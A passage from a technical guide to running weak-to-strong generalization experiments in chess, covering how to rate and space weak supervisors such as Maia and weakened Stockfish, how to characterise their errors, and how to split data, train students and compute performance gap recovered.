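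When two players are 800 points apart, having each play 200 games against a player halfway between them reduces the error in the estimated gap to 60 points, from 88 when they play all 400 games against each other. Using two intermediate players instead of one raises the error to 68. This method assumes that rating gaps add up, which can fail when the players have different kinds of weakness.

### Stockfish rated against Maia

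Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put two families of weak players, weakened Stockfish and Maia, on one scale. They wanted Lichess-style ratings for their own chess models and planned to measure them in games against weakened versions of Stockfish, so they first had to rate those versions. They ran Stockfish 16.1 at levels 1, 3 and 5 with 100 milliseconds per move, and played several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia-1100, Maia-1500 and Maia-1900 bots.

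| Stockfish level | Rating | Error (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1552 | 45.2 |
| 3 | 1842 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 2142 | 59 |

These are probably Stockfish's own Skill Levels, since Lichess's nominal rating for its level 1 is only 800. The errors look like rating deviations, which Zhang and colleagues report for their other results. If so, and if the errors are independent, the gap between levels 1 and 3 is 290 points, plus or minus about 130 for a 95 per cent interval (two deviations each way). The order of the levels is reliable, but the size of the steps between them is uncertain.

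The figure for level 5 is also an extrapolation. If the Maia-1900 bot was still rated near 1774, as it was in 2021, Stockfish at level 5 was almost 370 points stronger than the best opponent it met. An opponent rated near 2100 would have given a more reliable estimate. Stockfish's own calibration would put the three levels at roughly 1440, 1730 and 2200, which makes the gap between levels 3 and 5 about 470 points instead of 300. An experimenter who wanted evenly spaced supervisors would choose different settings depending on which scale they used.

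### Equal labels at unequal ratings

Even a well-measured rating gap doesn't determine how much better one player's labels are. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 and the 9-million-parameter ChessBench model 2025. But on the same 10,000 puzzles, the policy network solved 88.6 per cent and the ChessBench model 88.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

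The ChessBench model is rated 267 points below the policy network but is already as good at puzzles, so the rating gap does not make it a suitable weak supervisor there. The denominator of performance gap recovered is the strong ceiling's score minus the supervisor's. If the ceiling is near the policy network's present score, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless.

Monroe and colleagues found a clearer case, in which the lower-rated model solved more puzzles. Their older Leela network, choosing moves by policy, was rated 2096 and solved 82.1 per cent of the puzzles, while the 9-million model was rated 2044 and solved 86.2 per cent. The difference in rating is too small to be sure of, but the 9-million model was clearly better at the puzzles.

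Among people, ratings and move quality go together much more closely. The University at Buffalo notes compare players' moves with Stockfish 16 using an average error that gives less weight to mistakes in lopsided positions. At the September 2024 Olympiad, the relation was close to a straight line:

average error = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating

This gives 0.177 for a player rated 1600 and 0.088 for one rated 2400. The line describes people playing whole games under tournament conditions, and it may not hold for networks trained in different ways. The two networks with equal puzzle scores are good evidence that it wouldn't.

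So the experimenter should also measure each candidate on the supervision task, with the positions and the type of label the experiment will use. For best-move labels, the simplest measure is the share of positions in which the supervisor picks the gold engine's first choice. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3* lists looser versions, such as counting any move the engine rates as equal to its first choice, or any of its top three. For preferences between two moves, the measure is how often the supervisor prefers the move the gold engine rates higher.

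Accuracy counts a slightly inferior move and a move that loses the queen as equal mistakes. Centipawn loss separates them, but the University at Buffalo notes point out that the unit depends on the engine. It also gives too much weight to positions that are already decided. A better measure is win probability lost, which is the chance of winning after the gold engine's move minus the chance after the supervisor's move. With the conversion that Ruoss and colleagues used for ChessBench, a drop from 0 to −100 centipawns lowers the chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points, while a drop from +900 to +800 lowers it by only 1.5.

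Positions are also easier to collect than games. Regan (2012) notes that 50 games, a full year for some professionals, contain about 1,500 important decisions. But positions from the same game resemble one another, so 1,500 positions from 50 games carry less information than 1,500 from separate games. For a test set, it's easiest to take one position per game. With 10,000 such positions, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most half a percentage point.

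### An illustrative design with five supervisors

The following design shows how to combine these parts. The target ratings, sample sizes and thresholds are examples, and the experimenter would tune the settings of the three weakest players until their ratings were close to the targets.

| Player | Set-up | Target rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Maia-3 at a low rating setting, sampling its moves | 1300 |
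| B | Stockfish at a low Skill Level | 1550 |
| C | Maia-3 at a higher rating setting, sampling its moves | 1800 |
| D | ChessBench model, 9 million parameters | 2050 |
| E | ChessBench model, 270 million parameters (the anchor) | 2300 |
| Gold engine | Stockfish at full strength with a large node budget | about 3000 |

Neighbouring supervisors are 250 points apart, so the stronger should score 80.8 per cent. By the formula, measuring this gap with a standard error of 20 points takes about 490 games, assuming no draws, which rounds up to 500. Games between more distant pairs add little information about the size of the gaps, and 100 games per pair are enough to reveal a large inconsistency.

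| Gap | Pairs | Games per pair | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 500 | 80.8% |
| 500 | A–C, B–D, C–E | 100 | 94.7% |
| 750 | A–D, B–E | 100 | 98.7% |
| 1000 | A–E | 100 | 99.7% |

That makes 2,600 games, plus 100 between E and the gold engine. At a tenth of a second per move and 120 half-moves per game, all 2,700 would take about nine hours if played one after another. The 500-game matches need 250 openings, each played with both colours. Adding the four gaps between neighbouring players gives the rating difference between A and E, with a standard error of about 40 points.

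The experimenter should write down the acceptance rules before the first game:

1. **Rating gap.** The 95 per cent interval for each neighbouring gap must lie between 150 and 350 points. In a 500-game match the stronger player therefore has to score between about 372 and 426 points. The expected score is 404.
2. **Consistency.** When A plays C, B plays D or C plays E, the result must be within seven points of the fitted prediction. This is about three standard deviations. If C is expected to take 95 points from A and takes only 80, the two players don't fit on one scale, and the experimenter should report their direct results instead of a rating gap.
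3. **Label quality.** On 10,000 positions from separate games, each supervisor must be at least three percentage points more accurate than the next weaker one, and must lose less win probability on average. If exactly one of the two is right in 30 per cent of positions, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 1.1 points.
4. **Gold engine.** It must score at least 95 points out of 100 against E, where it expects 98. On 1,000 of the test positions, a search ten times as long must agree that its chosen move costs less than one percentage point of win probability in at least 99 per cent of cases.

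The check with a longer search matters more than the match, because the gold engine is used to label positions. A trained student should also play the gold engine, since the student may become much stronger than E.

A supervisor that fails the rating-gap check needs a new setting and a new set of games, because extending the old match until the score drifts into the accepted range would bias the result. Anyone who wants to stop a match early can use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the version the project uses to test changes to its engine.

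A supervisor can also meet the requirement for rating but not the one for label accuracy. This could easily happen between C and D, because one network imitates people and the other is trained on Stockfish's evaluations. If it does, and the experiment is about labels, the experimenter should space the supervisors by label accuracy and accept uneven rating gaps.

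## Checking what kind of weakness a supervisor has

Two supervisors with the same rating and label accuracy can pass every check in the previous section and still teach a student very different things. The outcome depends on which positions each supervisor gets wrong and whether the student can learn the pattern in those errors.

### Two supervisors that are right 70 per cent of the time

Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 positions and two supervisors (all the numbers are invented). In 3,000 of the positions an undefended pawn is bait, as in the opening trap described earlier, and the right move is to leave it alone. Supervisor R picks a wrong move at random in 30 per cent of positions of every kind. Supervisor S takes the pawn in all 3,000 and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Both are right in 70 per cent of positions, and if their mistakes are about equally serious, their ratings will be about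 the same.

Suppose the student can tell bait from a free pawn. R declines the pawn in 70 per cent of its labels for bait positions, so its student learns to assign a probability of about 0.7 to declining. If that student always plays its most probable move, it declines every time. S takes the pawn in every bait position, and its student learns to do the same. With enough labels, R's student approaches 100 per cent accuracy, while S's student stays at 70 per cent. If the strong ceiling is 100 per cent, the performance gap recovered is close to 100 per cent with R and zero with S.

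The same thing happens if each supervisor labels one position several times and the experimenter takes the majority. Even if R always picks the same wrong move when it errs, which is the hardest case, the majority is right this often:

| Labels per position | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 21 | 97% | 70% |

A student doesn't need 21 labels for one position, because labels for similar positions do the same job.

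Averaging labels works only if the supervisor chooses the right move more often than any other. The weakened Stockfish in the earlier example adds fresh random numbers to its scores at every move. At level 4, it chose the move its shallow search ranked first 38 per cent of the time and the runner-up 32 per cent. At level 0, the figures were 32 and 30 per cent. To tell the two moves apart reliably, a student would need roughly 800 labels from equivalent positions at level 4 and 6,000 at level 0. Even then, it would recover only the shallow search's first choice, and that search misses the same tactics every time.

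S's errors harm the student because they follow a pattern it can learn. If S erred in 3,000 fixed positions with nothing in common, the student might memorise those labels but could not generalise from them to new positions. S's errors would then affect the student much as R's do.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this for linear students, such as a new output layer on top of a fixed network. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. They also simulated a set of supervisors and ranked them by their own accuracy and by how well their students did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 when the errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai proved that unlabelled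 data alone can't determine which supervisor is better for a given student, so an experimenter needs some gold labels to choose. The theory uses squared error, which suits value labels better than best-move labels, and they tested it only on synthetic data.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also analyzes linear models and draws a similar distinction. A student can filter out noise in its teacher's labels, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits how well the student can do.

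### Outplaying the players in the training data

The main chess evidence on averaging comes from *Transcendence*, the 2024 study that rated weakened Stockfish against the Maia bots. Zhang and colleagues asked when a model that imitates a group of players can beat the best of them. Their theory assumes that k players, called experts, all label the same mix of positions and that the model has unlimited data. Each move has a reward, such as the chance of winning after it.

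A model that minimises the usual loss reproduces the average of the experts' move probabilities. If it samples its moves from that average, its expected reward is also an average:

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] ≤ R(best expert)

An average can't exceed its largest member, so a model that samples at temperature 1 never beats the best expert.

Lowering the temperature towards zero changes this, because always playing the move with the highest average amounts to a vote among the experts. The winning move needs more support than any other single move, but not a majority. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if this vote beats the best expert.

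They describe two cases in which the vote wins. In one, a single expert knows the best move but plays a random legal move with probability ρ. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.3, the best move has probability 0.7 + 0.3/30 = 0.71 and every other move has probability 0.01. At low temperature the model always plays the best move, so it beats the expert it was trained on.

In the other case the experts complement one another. Each plays perfectly in its own share of positions and at random everywhere else. Suppose there are ten experts, each perfect in a different tenth of the positions, and every position has 30 legal moves. Each expert finds the best move in 10 per cent of positions plus a thirtieth of the rest, or 13 per cent in all. In any given position, one expert plays the best move and the other nine choose at random, so the best move has an average probability of 0.13 and every other move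 0.03. A model that learns these averages and plays the most probable move is therefore right every time, although each of its teachers is right only 13 per cent of the time.

This depends on the nine spreading their votes across different moves. If just two of them always chose the tempting capture, it would average about 0.22, against 0.12 for the best move, and the model would choose it too.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three transformers with 50 million parameters each, called ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500 after the highest player rating in their training data. The models learned to predict the next character in the text of games. They received no board, player ratings or list of legal moves, and a model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each model's rating came from 100 games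 against each of three Stockfish levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, they didn't play above the level of their training data. ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed 1500 even at low temperature.

The first model's lead of roughly 500 points over its data is far larger than any plausible measurement error. The second model's lead of about 200 points is less certain, because each Stockfish opponent's rating was probably uncertain by 90 points or more either way.

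To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at low temperature against Stockfish level 1. For each of ChessFormer's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and compared Stockfish's evaluations. They repeated this for a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
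|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per move, concentrated in a small share of positions, some of which gained more than five points. This fits the usual picture of amateur chess, in which a player makes reasonable moves until one blunder at a critical moment. Voting removes these blunders if different players blunder in different ways.

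Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because its data were less diverse. They measured diversity as the entropy of the moves people chose in a position, divided by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. For example, if players split evenly between two of 32 legal moves, the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 5, which gives 0.2. The average ratio fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300, and fell again at 1500. They interpret this to mean that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one.

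This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The entropy figures cover only about 3,000 common positions per dataset, mostly from openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur once. Entropy also falls when players agree on good moves, so it doesn't show whether stronger players share more of their mistakes. Measuring diversity among only the wrong moves would be more informative. All three models also stopped near the same rating, which is suspicious. Perhaps 1500 is about as well as a network of this size can play from transcripts without the board as input. Training one on stronger players' games would test that.

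A simulation in the same study, where network size is not an issue, better supports the role of diversity. Five simulated experts labelled random points using noisy versions of the correct rule, and a simple linear student learned from them. The student beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

### What the labels contain and what the student brings

Zhang and colleagues say their results show the removal of errors, and that they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. A student can also beat its supervisor in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways by training language models on simulated experts' writings about a network of invented facts.

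**Denoising** is the averaging described above. Each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent random errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, but close to 20 per cent at temperature 1.

**Selection** can work even when most people share the same misconception, if those who know a subject write about it more often. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. This may be partly true of chess data, since players who know an opening well probably choose it more often.

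**Generalisation** means answering questions that none of the experts could. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that combine two facts, each known to a different expert. The model got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a simple shortcut, and over 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

The student in a weak-to-strong experiment may also have knowledge of its own. A Leela network plays far better than a club player even before it is trained on that player's labels. The labels may mainly bring out knowledge the network already has, which researchers call elicitation. This is the most important case for scalable oversight, because the supervisor lacks knowledge that the student has.

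Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure how much each source contributes. They used 12 pairs of language models on 15 language tasks and trained every student on gold labels for comparison. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the gold-trained student got right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, which they credit to elicitation. On questions that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained student got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42.2 per cent of the time, which they credit to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked.

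The second figure means that a student could score above the strong ceiling. On average the supervisors scored 79.2 per cent, the weakly supervised students 82.5 per cent and the gold-trained students 86.3 per cent, so the performance gap recovered is about 46 per cent. A student that got everything right that either the supervisor or the gold-trained student did would score 89.2 per cent. With that score as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is 33 per cent.

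Averaging could explain the 71.9 per cent as well as elicitation could, however. A student can average out supervisor R's random errors, so it would be right in many positions where R erred even if it knew no chess before training. An experimenter can control for this by training two students on the same labels, one with earlier chess training and one starting from random weights. Only the first has knowledge to elicit, so the difference between them is a rough estimate of what that knowledge contributed, although a pretrained network may also be better at averaging.

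### Similarity between supervisor and student

If part of the gain comes from knowledge that one model has and the other lacks, a supervisor should be more useful when its mistakes differ from the student's. Goel and colleagues tested this with measures of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If they actually agree in 79 per cent of cases, their error consistency is (0.79 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.5.

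Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which matters in chess, where a typical position has about thirty legal moves. It also uses the models' probabilities. If one player gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, they agree with probability 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.39. However, CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. In chess some wrong moves are much more tempting than others, so even two players trained separately may look similar.

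Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity before training and the student's gain was −0.85, so students gained more from supervisors less like themselves. Most of this relationship overlaps with the difference in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for how much more accurate the supervisor was than the untrained student, the correlation fell to −0.35, and the variation explained fell from 72 to 12 per cent. Similarity is therefore a modest predictor beyond accuracy, at least on these tasks.

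Similarity may not be a cause, either. Goel and colleagues point out that to establish causation they would need to make a model less similar without harming its abilities, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for language models. Causation is easier to test in chess. An experimenter could tune a Maia-3 supervisor and a weakened Stockfish to the same label accuracy, measure how similar each is to one student, and train a copy of that student on each set of labels.

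### What a low rating setting leaves in place

A supervisor's network can also contain more information than its labels show. When Maia-2 plays badly at a low rating setting, either its internal states lack information that a stronger player would use, or they contain that information but it has less influence on the move. *Playing Dumb* (November 2026) tested which explanation is right.

The study used probes, which are linear classifiers that predict from a network's internal state whether a fact about the board is true. It defined 172 such facts, or concepts. One is that the opponent attacks a piece on a given square more times than its owner defends it. Others concern forks, pins, open files and king safety. Each concept was true in half of the test positions, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The probes averaged about 96 per cent, and the typical variation across Maia-2's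 eleven rating settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93 per cent at the lowest.

The study then tried to recover strong moves from the low settings. It collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but finds the best move at some higher setting and every one above that. It retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities and holds 8.2 per cent of the network's parameters. It did this separately for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. Another method left the weights alone and amplified internal features associated with the concept. Best-move accuracy on new positions changed as follows:

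| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features instead raised the lowest figure only to 16.3 per cent. An output layer trained only on internal states from the highest setting reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band, so most of the recovery didn't require training on low-setting states.

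These numbers are more dramatic than they would be in ordinary play, because the positions were chosen so that Maia-2's lowest setting gets every one wrong and its highest setting gets every one right. The 14.4 per cent comes entirely from the other setting in that band, 1100 to 1199. The training targets were moves that Maia-2 already finds at its highest setting, so the experiment recovered only the model's own best play. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest.

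All 172 concepts describe the current board, and none requires looking ahead. Some stability is also expected because the rating enters Maia-2 only after feature extraction. The study is good evidence that a low rating setting preserves this kind of information, but it provides little evidence about whether Maia-2 at 1100 can still plan several moves ahead.

None of this matters much for an experiment that passes only the chosen moves to the student. If Maia-2 ignores an attack on its knight, the student's label is a move that loses the knight, whatever Maia-2's internal state contained.

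The kind of weakness a supervisor has matters if the student starts from the supervisor's weights. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a copy of Maia-2 on labels from Maia-2 set to a rating of 1100, and the copy ends up playing like a 1600-rated player. The copy may only have recovered play that Maia-2 could already produce at a higher rating setting, which a human supervisor's labels could not have supplied.

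Methods that use the supervisor's internal states have the same problem. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's hidden representations to estimate which of the teacher's labels to trust. With Maia-2 at a low rating setting, such a method could reject a label because the internal state represents a threat that the move ignored. A person rated 1100 might never have noticed the threat, so the method could look more effective than it would be with people. The original Maia networks, each trained on a single rating band, are probably a safer choice here, although they may also encode information that they don't use to choose moves.

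### Checks to run before labelling

To find out how random a supervisor's errors are, the experimenter can have it label the same positions twice with fresh random draws, then calculate the error consistency between the two runs. R would score about 0 and S would score 1. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two sets of answers are equally accurate, the score can be read as the probability that one copies the other's result. For example, two runs would score 0.5 if the second copied the first run's result in half of the positions and drew afresh in the others.

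A supervisor without randomness always scores 1 on this test, even if its errors follow no pattern. A partial solution is to test it on mirrored positions as well. Flipping the board from left to right leaves a position essentially unchanged once neither side can castle, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* used such flips to group equivalent endgames. If the supervisor errs in a position but not in its mirror image, the error probably comes more from accidents of the network's weights than from a rule a student could learn.

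The experimenter should also score the supervisor's most common move against the gold labels. For a model such as Maia-3, this is its top move. Suppose sampled labels are right 45 per cent of the time, the top move is right 52 per cent of the time, and the student reaches 52 per cent. The student beats its labels by seven points, but the experimenter could have got the same improvement by lowering the supervisor's temperature. Only a score above 52 per cent would suggest that the student did something besides average over the sampled labels.

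The next comparison is between the supervisor's errors and those of the untrained student, or between supervisors if the experiment pools their labels. The two players should have similar accuracies, because a mismatch limits how high error consistency can go. If one player is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, then in at least 20 per cent of positions one is right and the other wrong, and error consistency can't exceed about 0.41. A low score could then reflect the difference in skill rather than a difference in the kind of mistake. It's also worth recording how often both choose the same wrong move, since error consistency ignores which wrong move was chosen.

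The score also needs a margin of error. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing positions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculating the score. After many repetitions, the margin of error is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the scores. That range can still be about 0.2 wide with 400 trials in the test set, but it should shrink to roughly 0.04 with 10,000 positions. In chess, adding positions takes only computing time.

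Human data are harder to get in the right form because the experimenter needs positions that many people of the target rating have faced. For each position, the experimenter can then compare the share of people who erred with the share of the supervisor's sampled labels that are wrong. Klein and colleagues advise choosing the test set so that people are right half the time. Error consistency between the supervisor and people then gives the copying probability directly, even if the supervisor is more or less accurate than people are. When Klein and colleagues applied their methods to published comparisons of people and image-recognition models, they still found the general gap between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between models were too small to be statistically significant.

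A set of supervisors at different ratings allows a more demanding test. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* found common endgame positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. In its examples, the player to move has a forced win and a mistake lets the opponent draw. If the supervisors imitate people well, the higher-rated ones should also blunder more often in these positions, which probably wouldn't happen in a set made by weakening one engine step by step.

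Positions that recur this often come mainly from openings and simple endgames. For middlegames, where almost every position is new, the experimenter can add up the probabilities the supervisor assigns to all the moves the gold engine classifies as blunders. Among positions where this total is close to 20 per cent, about one player in five should have blundered. If only one in twenty did, the supervisor is making mistakes in places where people of that rating usually don't.

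## Labelling positions with a weak player and training a stronger student

Once the supervisor's rating, label accuracy and types of error are known, it can start labelling positions. In this experiment, the supervisor is Maia-3 set to a rating of 1500, the student is a larger network, and full-strength Stockfish supplies the gold labels. Any other supervisor from the earlier sections could replace Maia-3.

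### Choosing and splitting the positions

Lichess games between people are the easiest source of positions. Maia-3 was trained on games played up to July 2025, so the experimenter should use later ones. Otherwise the supervisor's training data may include the same positions and the moves people played in them.

The positions a player reaches also depend on how it plays. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes the resulting mismatch in Leela's networks, which learn from games played with search but reach different positions when they play without it. A student trained only on club players' games could have the same problem. This hardly matters if the experiment scores single positions, but if the student will play matches, it's better to take some training positions from its own games and have the supervisor label those too.

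The experimenter should split the data by game, not by position. A 40-move game gives about 80 positions, and consecutive positions differ by only one player's move, so splitting positions at random would put near-copies of the test positions into the training set. The research group EleutherAI used four separate sets in its language-model experiments: one to train the supervisor, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training, and one for the final test. Maia-3 is already trained, so the set that would have trained the supervisor can be used to compare methods during development. The set sizes below are examples.

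| Set | Positions | Weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000,000 | train the student | train the strong ceiling |
| Validation | 20,000 | decide when to stop the student | decide when to stop the ceiling's training |
| Development test | 10,000 | measure agreement with the supervisor | compare methods |
| Final test | 10,000 | measure agreement with the supervisor | score everything once |

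Splitting by game still leaves some positions in both the training and test sets, because many games start the same way. Ruoss and colleagues took the ChessBench training games from February 2023 and the test games from March, yet 14.7 per cent of the test positions, mostly from the first few moves, also appeared in the training set. For the puzzles, the overlap was only 1.33 per cent. They kept the repeats because removing them would have made the test set less like real games.

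This overlap would distort the comparison in a weak-to-strong experiment, because the student has memorised the supervisor's answers to the repeated positions while the strong ceiling has memorised the gold answers. Suppose that on new positions the supervisor scores 45 per cent, the student 57 and the ceiling 75. If 14.7 per cent of the test positions are repeats and both networks reproduce their training labels exactly, the student's measured score falls to 55.2 and the ceiling's rises to 78.7. The student then appears to close 30 per cent of the gap between supervisor and ceiling instead of 40.

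The simplest fix is to delete the repeated positions from the training set, which leaves the test set unchanged. Two boards that differ only in their move counters should count as repeats.

### What the supervisor hands over

A best-move label is a single move from Maia-3 that the student learns to predict. It can be Maia-3's top move or a move sampled from its probabilities. With sampled labels, the results should also include the accuracy of the top move.

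The experimenter could also train the student on all of Maia-3's move probabilities. This has the same effect as sampling a very large number of labels for each position, and the student learns faster. It is less realistic, though, since a human supervisor would normally give one answer.

A model with a rating input can easily label the same positions at several strengths. Recording Maia-2's top move at each of its eleven settings, as *Playing Dumb* did, would give eleven training sets that differ only in the supervisor's skill.

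With value labels, the student learns the supervisor's estimate of the chance of winning. Value labels have the clearest theory. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The errors are average squared differences from the true values, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's values and the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.040 on a scale where a certain win is 1, so it is typically off by 20 percentage points. If the misfit after training is 0.015, the student's error is at most 0.040 − 0.015 = 0.025, or about 16 points.

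The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Training gives the student the values closest to the supervisor's that it can produce, and the true values are also among those it can produce. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth then meet at a right angle or wider, so their squared lengths add up to no more than the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth.

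Misfit is easy to measure because it needs no gold labels. The conditions are harder to check. The student must be able to represent the true values, at least approximately, and must find the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels. The set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that any average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Convexity holds when only a linear output layer is trained on top of a fixed network, but usually not when the whole network is trained. A large misfit could also mean that the student is bad at chess.

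For preferences, the supervisor compares two moves. The student gives each move a score, and its predicted probability that the supervisor prefers move a to move b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b)))

where s_a and s_b are the two scores. Burns and colleagues used this formula to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Students there usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the performance gap, much less than on their other tasks. A chess experiment could test whether preference labels are the reason, by giving the same student best-move labels and preferences from the same supervisor.

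*A chess training app for imitation learning* describes one way to choose the pairs. The app takes positions from Lichess games where the choice of move mattered, and asks the user to choose between the move a person played and Stockfish's move. Difficulty depends partly on the difference in winning chances between the two moves. The median difference is 0.44 in the app's lowest rating band and 0.19 in its 2000 to 2400 band. On positions where a person had played a plausible bad move, Maia agreed with Stockfish about half the time and chose a move at least as bad as the person's about a quarter of the time.

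This method suits an app, but it would leak information in an experiment. If every pair contains Stockfish's first choice, the student learns that one of two moves is the gold answer, when it should have to find that answer among about thirty moves. Drawing both moves from the supervisor's or the student's own candidates avoids this. A commenter on the app also notes that players often go wrong because they never consider the right move. A supervisor that only chooses between two moves can't make that mistake.

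### Easy or contested positions

Training only on easy positions would reduce label errors, because a supervisor makes fewer mistakes there. To test how well this kind of training carries over to harder positions, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on easy chess puzzles with gold labels. They capped the puzzles' Lichess difficulty rating, which is based on how often people solve each puzzle, at limits between 800 and 1300. Even the models trained on puzzles rated up to 800 did well on the full test set. On puzzles rated above 2000, though, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

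They also tried keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only about 60 per cent accurate, but no longer helped once they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. The pattern was the same for language tasks and chess.

Labels are less reliable in contested positions, where the supervisor gives two moves similar probabilities, but the student also has the most room to improve on the supervisor there. A natural mix of easy and contested positions is probably the best default. The experimenter can record each position's difficulty and report results for the two groups separately.

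### Training the student and measuring its ceiling

The student can be a new network with random weights or one that already plays chess. If it already plays, the labels may also bring out skill it has from earlier training.

A pretrained student may play better before fine-tuning than after. A strong Leela network fine-tuned on Maia-3's moves will probably get worse at chess as it learns to imitate them. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in their puzzle experiment, where large students with very weak supervisors sometimes scored lower than the same models with no puzzle training.

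So the experimenter should always report the student's score before training. Goel and colleagues describe the better case, in which a student starts at 60 per cent, learns from a 70 per cent supervisor and ends at 75 per cent.

One way to make the task less trivial for a Leela network is to remove its output layer, freeze the rest and train a new output layer on the weak labels. The frozen layers still encode what the network learned about chess, but the new layer must learn from the labels how to turn that into moves. With value labels and a linear output layer, this design also meets the convexity condition in Charikar and colleagues' theorem.

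To measure the strong ceiling, the experimenter trains a second copy of the student from the same starting weights, on the same positions and for up to the same number of steps, changing only the labels. A ceiling taken from Leela's published rating, or from a network trained on ten times as many positions, would also reflect differences other than the labels.

The number of labels also affects the result. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited labels that simply fits them should copy its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear models in which the student has exactly the same capacity as its teacher but a limited number of labels. The student then cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, which can let it do better. A result at one size may not hold at another, so it's worth training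 on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million labels.

Training for too long can cause the same problem, because the student may improve at first and then start copying the supervisor's errors. The experimenter has to choose the stopping point using weak labels, because gold labels would not exist in the real problem. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best gold score, which they rightly call cheating, would have closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

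### Performance gap recovered

The main result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor chooses the gold move in 45 per cent of the test positions, the student in 57 per cent and the strong ceiling in 75 per cent. Then

PGR = (57 − 45) / (75 − 45) = 12/30 = 0.4

The student has closed 40 per cent of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student performs as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as gold ones. PGR is negative if the student is worse than its supervisor and above 1 if it beats the ceiling.

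PGR leaves out the student's score before training. If the student in this example had started at 65 per cent, the PGR would still be 0.4, even though training on weak labels had lowered the student's score by eight points.

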